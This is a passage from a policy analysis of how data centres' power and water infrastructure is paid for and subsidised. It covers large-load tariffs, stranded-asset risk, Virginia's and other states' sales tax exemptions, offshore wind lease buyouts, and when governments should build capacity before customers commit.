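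The estimate's size looks plausible. Spread over ten years and about 50 GW of new data centres, roughly what EPRI expects by 2030, $55 billion is $110 per kilowatt a year. This matches the table's figure for the site that pays for both the network and a $150 million upgrade. But the total would shrink if fewer data centres opened or FERC wrote a milder rule. The total is also small compared with the national electricity bill. Shared among all US customers, $3.5 billion a year would save a typical home about $9 a year, although homes near clusters of data centres could save much more.

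Transmission makes up only about 15 per cent of a retail bill, according to *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* (Kircher and Cha, 2026). For the rest of the bill, BAAJA offers states a set of further protections called the "Ratepayer Protection Floor". Utilities must report their sales to data centres separately, which should make subsidies easier to find. Evergreen Action says the floor will keep families from paying for data centres that close or never open. Kircher and Cha reply that most of these steps are voluntary, so protection depends on each state's regulators. Their argument is stronger on power stations and local wires, because the floor can't guarantee protection if states may ignore it.

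Kircher and Cha also point out that BAAJA does not protect gas customers, who may have to pay for pipelines to data centres. They fear that higher grid charges will drive developers to build their own gas plants. This fear is probably exaggerated. Charging both amounts would cost a 100 MW site around $11 million a year, compared with the $1.9 billion of computing it might sell by opening a year earlier. Developers build gas plants mainly because grid connections are slow.

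### Water and sewage works

Water utilities recover their costs in much the same way, but they usually charge by volume, which works poorly for data centres. The two wet designs from the earlier table show this for a site with 100 MW of computing. We assume that new capacity costs $2 for each litre a day, that the utility must recover 10 per cent of this cost every year, and that water sells for $2 per thousand litres.

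| Cooling design | Annual cost of new capacity | Annual water bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers all year | $1.06 million | $1.75 million |
| Evaporation on hot days only | $0.56 million | $0.22 million |

The site that saves water for most of the year does not cover the cost of the works built for its hottest day. Other customers pay the remaining $340,000, plus the cost of treating the water. As with electricity, the utility can remedy this by charging for reserved capacity, whether or not the data centre uses it, or by asking for the money in advance. Sewage works need a similar charge based on the largest daily discharge.

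In The Dalles, Oregon, Google agreed in 2021 to pay $28.5 million up front for water works to supply its new data centres. The city would own the works, and residents did not have to borrow to build them. Residents still depend on Google, because its data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. If such a customer left, the city would still have to staff and repair the works with much less income. Unlike a construction grant, a long contract with a minimum payment would cover that risk.

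Small systems have the most to gain from these terms but are the least able to negotiate them. A power company with a million customers can absorb the loss from one bad contract, but a town of 10,000 people that borrows $30 million for a treatment plant owes $3,000 per resident.

### Does making data centres pay remove the risk?

A stranded asset is equipment built for demand that never comes or that ends early. The risk is unusually high with data centres because grid equipment far outlasts the AI chips it serves. The table uses the earlier example of the $40 million substation, which a utility builds for a 100 MW customer that leaves after 12 years and is not replaced.

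| Protection | Cost left to other customers |
|---|---|
| Minimum payments for 12 years | $28 million |
| The same, plus an exit fee of $15.3 million | $12.7 million |
| Recovery of the full cost within the contract | None |
| Payment in advance | None |

After 12 years of payments, most of the cost remains because the utility has recovered only 12 of its 40 years of depreciation. Shortening the recovery period to 12 years would raise the first year's charge for depreciation and return from $4.2 million to about $6.5 million, which a successful data centre could easily afford. Utilities have a reason to prefer the longer period, though, because they earn a return only on money they have not yet recovered.

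The utility also has to be able to collect an exit fee. Many data centres belong to a company that rents the building to a technology firm and has no other assets. If the tenant leaves and the owner goes bankrupt, the utility is left with only the collateral it holds. A guarantee from the tenant or a parent company would be safer than a large fee that the utility may be unable to collect. Peskoe told Heatmap that customers need a firm contract under which the data centre pays the full cost of serving it.

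Power stations and regional lines are harder to protect. If a utility builds a $600 million gas plant for the 300 MW site and recovers the cost over 30 years, a 14-year contract leaves $320 million unpaid. The plant could probably serve somebody else if only one data centre closed. But if demand for AI computing fell sharply, many would close or cancel at the same time, and the utility would struggle to find new customers. In markets such as Texas, the owners of independent power stations would bear much of that loss. In states where utilities own the stations, regulators would have to decide whether shareholders or households bear it.

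Advance payment can remove nearly all the risk to other customers from a dedicated substation or water main. It can't do this for a regional line approved based on a forecast, because data centres that never arrive won't have agreed to pay for it. For those lines, accurate forecasts protect customers better than any tariff, and building in stages would let planners stop if the demand failed to appear.

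## How should a government divide its support between data centres and supporting infrastructure?

A data centre can pay in advance for a substation that only it will use, but a regional transmission line needs financial backing years before its customers sign contracts. A government could take on some of the risk that those customers never sign. Most US states instead support data centres directly, mainly by exempting their equipment from tax.

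### What data centres receive

Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres is the best documented example. Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) explains that a company generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs to qualify. A qualifying company can buy servers, software, chillers and backup generators without paying sales tax. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) shows that companies saved $1.94 billion on purchases of $33.2 billion in the year to June 2025. Two years earlier they had saved $929 million.

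Suppose the 300 MW example site needs $9 billion of exempt equipment. Virginia's exemption would save the owner about $530 million. The owner would save again each time it replaced the servers, typically after about five years.

States have badly underestimated what these exemptions would cost. Texas expected in 2023 to give up about $130 million in 2025, but the cost passed $1 billion, according to AJC (2026). *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) puts the cost for 2026 at $1.3 billion or more. In Illinois the annual cost rose from $10 million to $370 million in four years, Bloomberg Government reports. Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664 per cent, to $2.5 billion, according to a study by the campaign group Good Jobs First that AutoInformed reposted. Bloomberg Government puts Georgia's cost at $625 million, so even the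 present cost is uncertain. Fourteen states don't disclose their costs, News From The States reports.

By March 2026 more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their tax exemptions for data centres (Moore, 2026, *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*). Arizona's budget froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*), and Ohio's governor stopped granting new ones. Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for data centres' electricity, and the AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Limit Corporate Tax Exemptions* recommends that other states do the same. Without such exemptions, new data centres could cost over 7 per cent more (Collins, 2026, *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*).

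Virginia's Senate tried to repeal the exemption. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats objected that repeal would break the state's promise, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. The compromise kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity until June 2028. The example site would pay up to $29 million a year under the new tax and save an average of about $105 million a year through the exemption.

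The new tax can raise at most $600 million a year, and the state will refund anything above that (News From The States). Data centres would reach the cap by using about 55 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 6.2 GW.

Local governments often add their own support. Some in Virginia have cut their property tax on computer equipment to attract data centres, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. Governments can also lease public land for less than a private owner would charge. This discount is hard to find in a budget because no money leaves the treasury.

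In November 2025 the British government offered data centres in some of its AI Growth Zones electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England, starting in April 2027. At the Scottish rate the example site would save up to £63 million a year. The discount is largest where wind farms often produce more than the lines can carry, so it encourages developers to build where there is spare power. Virginia's exemption doesn't create this incentive, because its value doesn't depend on where the grid is congested.

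### What supporting infrastructure receives

Power lines, power stations and water works get public support in more varied forms, and the headline amounts measure different things.

| Form of support | US example | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $10.5 billion for grid upgrades in the 2021 infrastructure law | The whole amount |
| Loan or guarantee | $1.6 billion federal guarantee for AEP's power lines in 2025 | Cheap credit, and losses if the borrower defaults |
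| Tax credit | Federal credits for new nuclear plants and batteries | Tax revenue |
| Guaranteed return | A utility's right to recover the cost of an approved line | Nothing from the budget, but customers carry the risk |

A $100 million grant costs the treasury $100 million, but a loan of the same size costs much less if the borrower repays it. Suppose a water utility borrows $100 million for ten years at 3 per cent, when a bank would charge 7 per cent, and repays it all at the end. It saves $4 million a year in interest, which is worth about $28 million today. AEP expected its $1.6 billion guarantee to save customers about $275 million in financing costs. The $1.6 billion can't meaningfully be added to the $1.94 billion in tax that companies saved in Virginia, because it is the amount guaranteed, not the amount saved.

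Guaranteed returns can be the most valuable form of support, although they rarely appear in lists of subsidies. FERC can let a company recover the full cost of a line it abandons for reasons beyond its control. British regulators use a "cap and floor" for some undersea power cables. Customers top up the owner's revenue if it falls below the floor and receive the excess if it rises above the cap.

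A government can support both data centres and infrastructure without comparing the two, as Texas does. In November 2025 its voters set aside up to $1 billion a year of sales tax revenue for water supplies, starting in 2027. The state's tax exemption for data centres already costs more than that each year.

### Paying developers to give up wind leases

Some public money has gone towards reducing the amount of new power generation planned. Since March 2026 the Interior Department has paid six companies $3.9 billion to give up offshore wind leases, according to Roll Call's *New critique of offshore wind clawbacks* (2026). The money comes from a fund that normally pays for court judgments and settlements. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, puts the planned wind farms' combined capacity at 19.2 GW, while BlueGreen Alliance's *Tracking Trump’s Wasteful Offshore Wind Buyouts* (2026)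 puts it at 21.15 GW.

If the farms had averaged 40 per cent of their 19.2 GW capacity, they would have generated about 67 TWh a year, enough for 25 sites like the example. None of that power would have arrived soon, and the companies might never have built some of the farms, since Congress cut tax credits for wind in 2025. The $3.9 billion refunds money the companies had paid for their leases, so it isn't an ordinary subsidy.

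Interior Secretary Doug Burgum defends the payments by saying Americans deserve an energy system that doesn't depend on costly subsidies or on technologies that can't meet current demand (OPB, *Trump administration's latest buyback of offshore wind leases*, 2026). Wind farms do need backup to serve a load as steady as a data centre. The Interior Department's *Interior Announces New Energy Agreement to Strengthen American Energy Security* also says the settlements encourage investment in more reliable sources.

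The companies promised to put the money into other energy projects, but the agreements don't specify how much capacity those projects must add. TotalEnergies received $928 million, and the department pointed to its investment in a Texas plant that exports liquefied gas. The company had announced its decision to invest in the plant's fourth unit six months before the deal. Exported gas also doesn't power American data centres, and the plant competes for gas with the power stations that supply them.

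Permits were the main obstacle for at least one company, RWE, which got back $1.22 billion and said it saw no way to get permits for its projects in the foreseeable future. The government could have granted the permits or left the leases in place for a later administration. In August, a federal judge ordered the Defense Department to resume its security reviews of onshore wind farms. Such policies hinder the effort to connect data centres faster, particularly near the east coast, where PJM is already short of generating capacity.

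### Why the smallest capacity sets the limit

Buildings, power and cooling are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the others. The computing load a region can run is therefore the smallest of the three:

Usable capacity = the smallest of (buildings, deliverable power, cooling)

Suppose a region has buildings for 500 MW, power for 300 MW and cooling for 400 MW.

| What the government adds | Buildings | Power | Cooling | Usable capacity |
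|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 MW | 300 MW | 400 MW | 300 MW |
| 100 MW of buildings | 600 MW | 300 MW | 400 MW | 300 MW |
| 100 MW of power | 500 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| 200 MW of power | 500 MW | 500 MW | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| 200 MW of power and 100 MW of cooling | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW | 500 MW |

Splitting the support equally among the three would waste most of it. Subsidising more buildings can even do harm, because it brings more applicants into the connection queue for the same 300 MW. Some of the subsidy would then go to landowners whose plots already have a grid connection, since developers could bid more for those plots.

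Real limits are more flexible than those in this formula. If the grid can deliver 300 MW for 200 hours a year and 400 MW the rest of the time, data centres that cut their demand during those 200 hours could use 398 MW on average. That is almost as good as a new line, and the Duke study suggests that many US grids have room of this kind. On-site generators can also raise the power limit. Dry cooling would save water here but worsen the power shortage, which is already the most severe.

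The constraint on data centres can also change before the support takes effect. Because a long transmission line takes years to build, a government that starts one today should ask what will be scarce in the early 2030s. Power will probably still be scarce in many places then, and if buildings run short instead, private developers can add them fairly quickly.

### Would the investment have come anyway?

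Support is additional if it produces something that private investors would not have paid for. Whether Virginia's exemption is additional depends on how many data centres would otherwise have gone elsewhere. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption.

The Virginia Department of Taxation uses that figure to argue that the exemption more than pays for itself. Its model compares two years of exemptions, worth $3.23 billion, with the $5.35 billion in other state and local taxes that the department expects from the data centres over about five years. The result changes greatly if the 90 per cent is wrong, so the last two rows below apply the department's method to other shares.

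| Investment that would leave without the exemption | Sales tax gained by ending it | Other taxes lost | Net effect on state and local budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $0.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.25 billion worse |
| 75 per cent | $0.8 billion | $4.0 billion | About the same |
| 50 per cent | $1.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.2 billion better |

The net effect in the last column also accounts for the $3.23 billion cost of the present exemption. A government therefore can't treat the whole cost of an exemption as money it could spend on power lines. At 90 per cent, repeal would bring in only a tenth of the nominal sales tax revenue and lose far more than that in other taxes.

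The 90 per cent figure may be too high. Data centre companies say that the exemption matters to where they build, but they benefit from saying so. Northern Virginia would also keep its dense fibre network and nearby customers without the exemption. The model may overstate the exemption's effect too, because it counts existing jobs as kept by the exemption, on the assumption that old data centres might close if they had to pay tax on new servers. On the other hand, most competing states offer similar exemptions, and servers are expensive enough for a tax of almost 6 per cent to affect a choice between two good sites.

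Even on the department's figures, local governments get most of the benefit. They collect $3.6 billion of the expected $5.35 billion, mainly in property taxes, while the state collects $1.7 billion, or about 53 cents for each dollar of exemption. JLARC estimated 48 cents. The state, which bears most of the exemption's cost, therefore loses money on it while counties gain. Virginia could reasonably ask those counties to pay for some of the new water works and substations.

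The answer also differs at the national level, because a data centre that Virginia's exemption draws away from Ohio is a gain for Virginia but not for the United States. Every state has a reason to match the others' exemptions, and a state that repeals its own alone may lose projects. Neighbouring states could avoid losing projects to each other by agreeing to end or limit their exemptions together, though each would be tempted to break the agreement.

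Public support for infrastructure can also go to projects that would have been built anyway. A utility that earns a regulated return on a new substation will usually build it without a grant. Public money is more likely to be needed for a transmission line across several states, where no single company can collect from everyone who benefits, or for a treatment plant in a small town that can't borrow enough to build one.

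### Who else benefits, and for how long?

A public subsidy is easier to justify if it has spillovers, meaning gains to people other than its recipient. The case is therefore stronger for a regional power line, which can serve homes, factories and wind farms as well as data centres, than for a substation that serves only one data centre.

Data centres have spillovers too. JLARC estimates that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, and in five localities with established data centres it provides from less than 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue. Most of the economic benefit comes from construction. A 250,000-square-foot building may need 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it opens. In fiscal 2025 the exemption cost about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 people working directly at the data centres that reported to the state.

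Data centres made up 84 per cent of the capital investment that Virginia's development agency tracked between fiscal 2022 and 2024, according to the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. That figure overstates the benefit to the state because 68 per cent of the spending in 2025 went on tax-exempt equipment and software, much of which comes from elsewhere.

A publicly supported power line also remains if the data centre it serves closes, whereas servers are replaced every few years and need new support each time. JLARC suggested that Virginia could switch to a partial exemption after 2035, because most of the economic gain comes from building a data centre, but the full exemption subsidises new servers long afterwards.

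### Is the constraint money or permission?

A larger subsidy does little for a project that lacks permission. A larger tax credit would not have changed New Mexico's rejection of the SunZia line in 2018. A government could have helped more by paying for earlier talks with the military and affected tribes, or by hiring staff to finish the reviews.

Public funding can also fail when equipment is scarce, as Texas found with its loan fund for gas plants. When factories are already full, cheap loans mostly help buyers outbid each other. A loan to expand a transformer factory is more useful because it adds to supply, although the factory may take years to open and will need lasting demand.

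A public loan can help substantially when permission and equipment are both available. It is most likely to do so for the water and sewage works of small towns, which have few customers to share the debt.

### When to build before customers commit

Anticipatory investment means building network capacity before a particular customer has committed to use it. It can save years, but it may leave a stranded asset. Suppose *p* is the chance that the demand arrives, *B* is the value of the delay avoided if it does, and *S* is the cost left over if it doesn't. Building early is worthwhile on average if:

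*pB* > (1 − *p*)*S*

Rearranging gives *p* > *S* ÷ (*B* + *S*). If *B* is $300 million and *S* is $400 million, the threshold is 400 ÷ 700, or about 57 per cent. Building early loses $50 million on average if the chance of demand is 50 per cent, and gains $90 million if it is 70 per cent.

The threshold moves a great deal with the details. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Case | *B* | *S* | Chance of demand needed |
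|---|---|---|---|
| Build the whole line now | $300 million | $400 million | 57 per cent |
| Build it where other customers could use half its value | $300 million | $200 million | 40 per cent |
| Buy the route and get the permits, but don't build yet | $150 million | $30 million | 17 per cent |
| Build it all when the public receives only a fifth of the benefit | $60 million | $400 million | 87 per cent |

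The third row gives governments a good reason to prepare routes early, since permits and land take much of the time on a long line but little of the money. The fourth row shows why it matters who gets *B*. Opening a data centre a year early is worth a great deal to its owner, and a government that counts this gain as a public benefit will build too much. The government can count more of the gain if the owner has agreed to pay for the line through a large-load tariff.

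Estimating *p* is the hardest part. Most proposed data centres are never built, but a line may need only one of several to go ahead. If five developers near the route each have an independent 20 per cent chance of building, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, which is above the threshold. But the chances are not independent, because all five may cancel if demand for AI computing collapses, so the true figure could be much closer to 20 per cent. Developers also have reason to sound confident because they want the line. A deposit they would lose by withdrawing is better evidence than a letter of interest, and it also reduces *S*.

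Texas took a similar risk in the late 2000s, when its regulators approved about 3,600 miles of power lines to windy parts of the state before most of the wind farms existed. The lines were finished by early 2014 and cost about $7 billion, compared with an early estimate of about $5 billion. Wind companies then used much of the capacity. The risk was lower than it would be for lines built for a single data centre, because the wind was certain to remain and many companies could use it.

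### The case for speed

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) argues that the United States must build quickly to keep its lead in AI. Anthropic, which develops AI models, expected the country to need at least 50 GW of power capacity for AI by 2028. It reported that the United States had added several dozen gigawatts of generation in a year, while China had added more than 400 GW. It wants the government to lease federal land for data centres, which would avoid state and local zoning, and to speed up environmental reviews. It also proposes loans and guarantees for makers of turbines and grid equipment.

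The Biden administration had shared much of this aim. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), published that January, called for faster permits and connections to preserve the country's lead. But the administration also wanted the new data centres to use clean power and not to raise other customers' bills.

Critics can object that Anthropic itself needs the computing capacity, and that almost any company can describe its own project as a national priority. The policy could also take away residents' say over noise and land while the profits go elsewhere. Supporters can reply that delay also harms the public if computing for research or defence moves to countries with weaker protections.

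The argument supports some kinds of help much better than others. Loans to transformer factories would help every customer waiting for a substation. Federal land helps little if it has no power. A national interest in AI does not justify Virginia outbidding Ohio, since a data centre in either state adds the same capacity to the country. Anthropic calculated that the largest sites would need their approvals by 2026 to operate by 2028, so most support that begins now will come too late to help meet that date.

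### The case for shared infrastructure first

Senator Martin Heinrich, who helped to negotiate BAAJA, comes close to this position. He has pressed for more transmission between regions and for data centres to pay more of its cost. The complements example supports his view wherever power is the scarce complement. Transmission lines would also still be useful if the AI boom ended.

The main objection to funding power lines is that governments may build them in the wrong places. New regional lines also take too long to help a data centre planned for 2029. Governments can reduce the first risk by preparing several routes and building only those that attract deposits. The delay is harder to address, but it is mostly a reason to start with upgrades to existing lines, which can finish in two or three years, and not a reason to subsidise servers in the meantime.

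Another worry is that rich technology companies will get a public grid at everyone else's expense. Whether they do depends on how governments recover the money. With a public loan that data centres repay through their charges, the government shares the risk of building a power line early, but the data centres still pay for the line.

### The case for neutrality

In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, Walczak (2026) argues that sales tax exemptions for data centres aren't subsidies. Walczak is a tax specialist at the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. The argument starts from the principle that a sales tax should fall on households' final purchases. If a state taxes a data centre's servers, the data centre passes some of the tax on to a clothes shop that uses its cloud service. The shop raises its prices, and its customers then pay sales tax on a price that already includes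 tax.

Factories rarely face this problem. Walczak counts 46 states that exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. Thirty-eight exempt new data centre equipment or have no sales tax, but only two exempt it automatically for all data centres. The others attach conditions, such as a minimum investment, which makes ordinary tax treatment look like a special favour.

Critics reply that many digital services escape sales tax, so the state may never collect anything. Walczak answers that much of the output goes to other businesses, whose products the state can tax. That is a good reason to tax consumers' digital services directly instead of taxing servers. But it doesn't help a state that has to make up a $1.9 billion shortfall in the meantime. Every sales tax also already covers some business purchases.

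Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington would reach neutrality differently. He wants to end the state's last exemption for new data centres and make developers pay for the power they use, according to Robinson in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. Ferguson and Walczak disagree about taxing servers, but Walczak's view of sales tax is compatible with making users pay their own costs. A state could exempt servers automatically, as it exempts machine tools, and still charge data centres in full for their use of the grid.

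Virginia's new electricity tax is a poor version of that charge. Its rate is the same whatever the time of day and however full the local power lines are, so it raises money without encouraging data centres to use the grid when and where there is room. A charge on demand in the busiest hours would raise money and provide that encouragement.

Neutrality between industries can also leave a gap in investment. If every customer pays only for the capacity it needs today, nobody may pay for a larger power line that would be cheaper for all of them in ten years. A government can plan and finance that line and still be neutral between industries.

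### The case for limiting growth

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits for very large data centres to limit growth. Letting a tax exemption expire is a slower way to do this, and JLARC offers it as an option if Virginia's legislature decides that the energy costs outweigh the economic gains.

JLARC's forecasts partly support this position. If data centre growth were unconstrained, Virginia's power demand would double within ten years. Meeting half of that unconstrained demand would take a new 1,500 MW gas plant about every two years for 15 years, if the state's clean energy law were ignored. By 2040 a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month for generation and transmission, before inflation.

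Limits may also push data centres to a state with dirtier power or weaker rules, and the first state would then lose customers who could have helped to pay for its grid. Supporters reply that it is worse to connect customers the grid can't serve. A limit tied to actual capacity addresses both concerns better than a fixed ban. JLARC recommends that Virginia confirm that utilities may delay, but not refuse, service to large customers when the grid can't support them. New connections could then resume as soon as a new line or power station opened, and data centres that accepted cuts at times of peak demand could connect first.

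### Northern and Southwest Virginia

The tests lead to different answers even within Virginia. The north of the state already has many data centres, while some poorer areas in the southwest want them for the tax revenue but struggle to attract them.

| Test | Northern Virginia | Southwest Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce? | Power lines and generation | Power, large flat sites and nearby customers |
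| Would companies come anyway? | Many probably would | Few would |
| Who else could use new infrastructure? | Many existing homes and businesses | A factory, if one comes |
| Main risk | Higher bills and a longer queue | An empty site |

Extra support for data centres would achieve little in the north. Dominion had 70,000 MW of large-load requests at the end of 2025, while the state's data centre industry used about 5,050 MW in 2024. Many of those requests are surely speculative, but even a tenth of them would more than double the industry's demand. Public effort there should go into restringing existing power lines, approving new ones and rewarding data centres that cut demand at the peak. Companies in the area can afford to pay for this work, so the state may need to provide little more than planning, permits and perhaps loans. The state could end the exemption in the north alone, but JLARC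 warns that this would do less to slow demand across the state, because growth is already spreading south towards Richmond.

In southwest Virginia, a sales tax exemption can't make up for a missing substation. JLARC thinks some of these areas could compete for AI training data centres, which don't need to be close to users, if they prepared suitable sites in advance. It recommends clarifying that the state's industrial site grants can cover data centres. These grants are more likely to bring investment that wouldn't have happened otherwise in the southwest than in the north, and a factory could also use a level site with power and water.

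The county should still be careful about how much it builds. Suppose a site with a substation costs $60 million, half of that value would still be useful to a factory, and an early data centre would bring the public $45 million in benefits (all figures are invented). *S* is then $30 million, and the chance of a customer has to be above 40 per cent to justify building. A remote county with no serious enquiries probably falls short of that. It could spend $3 million on surveys, an option to buy the land and a grid study, and order the transformer when a company puts down a deposit. The customer would wait two or three years for the substation, but the county would risk only $3 million.
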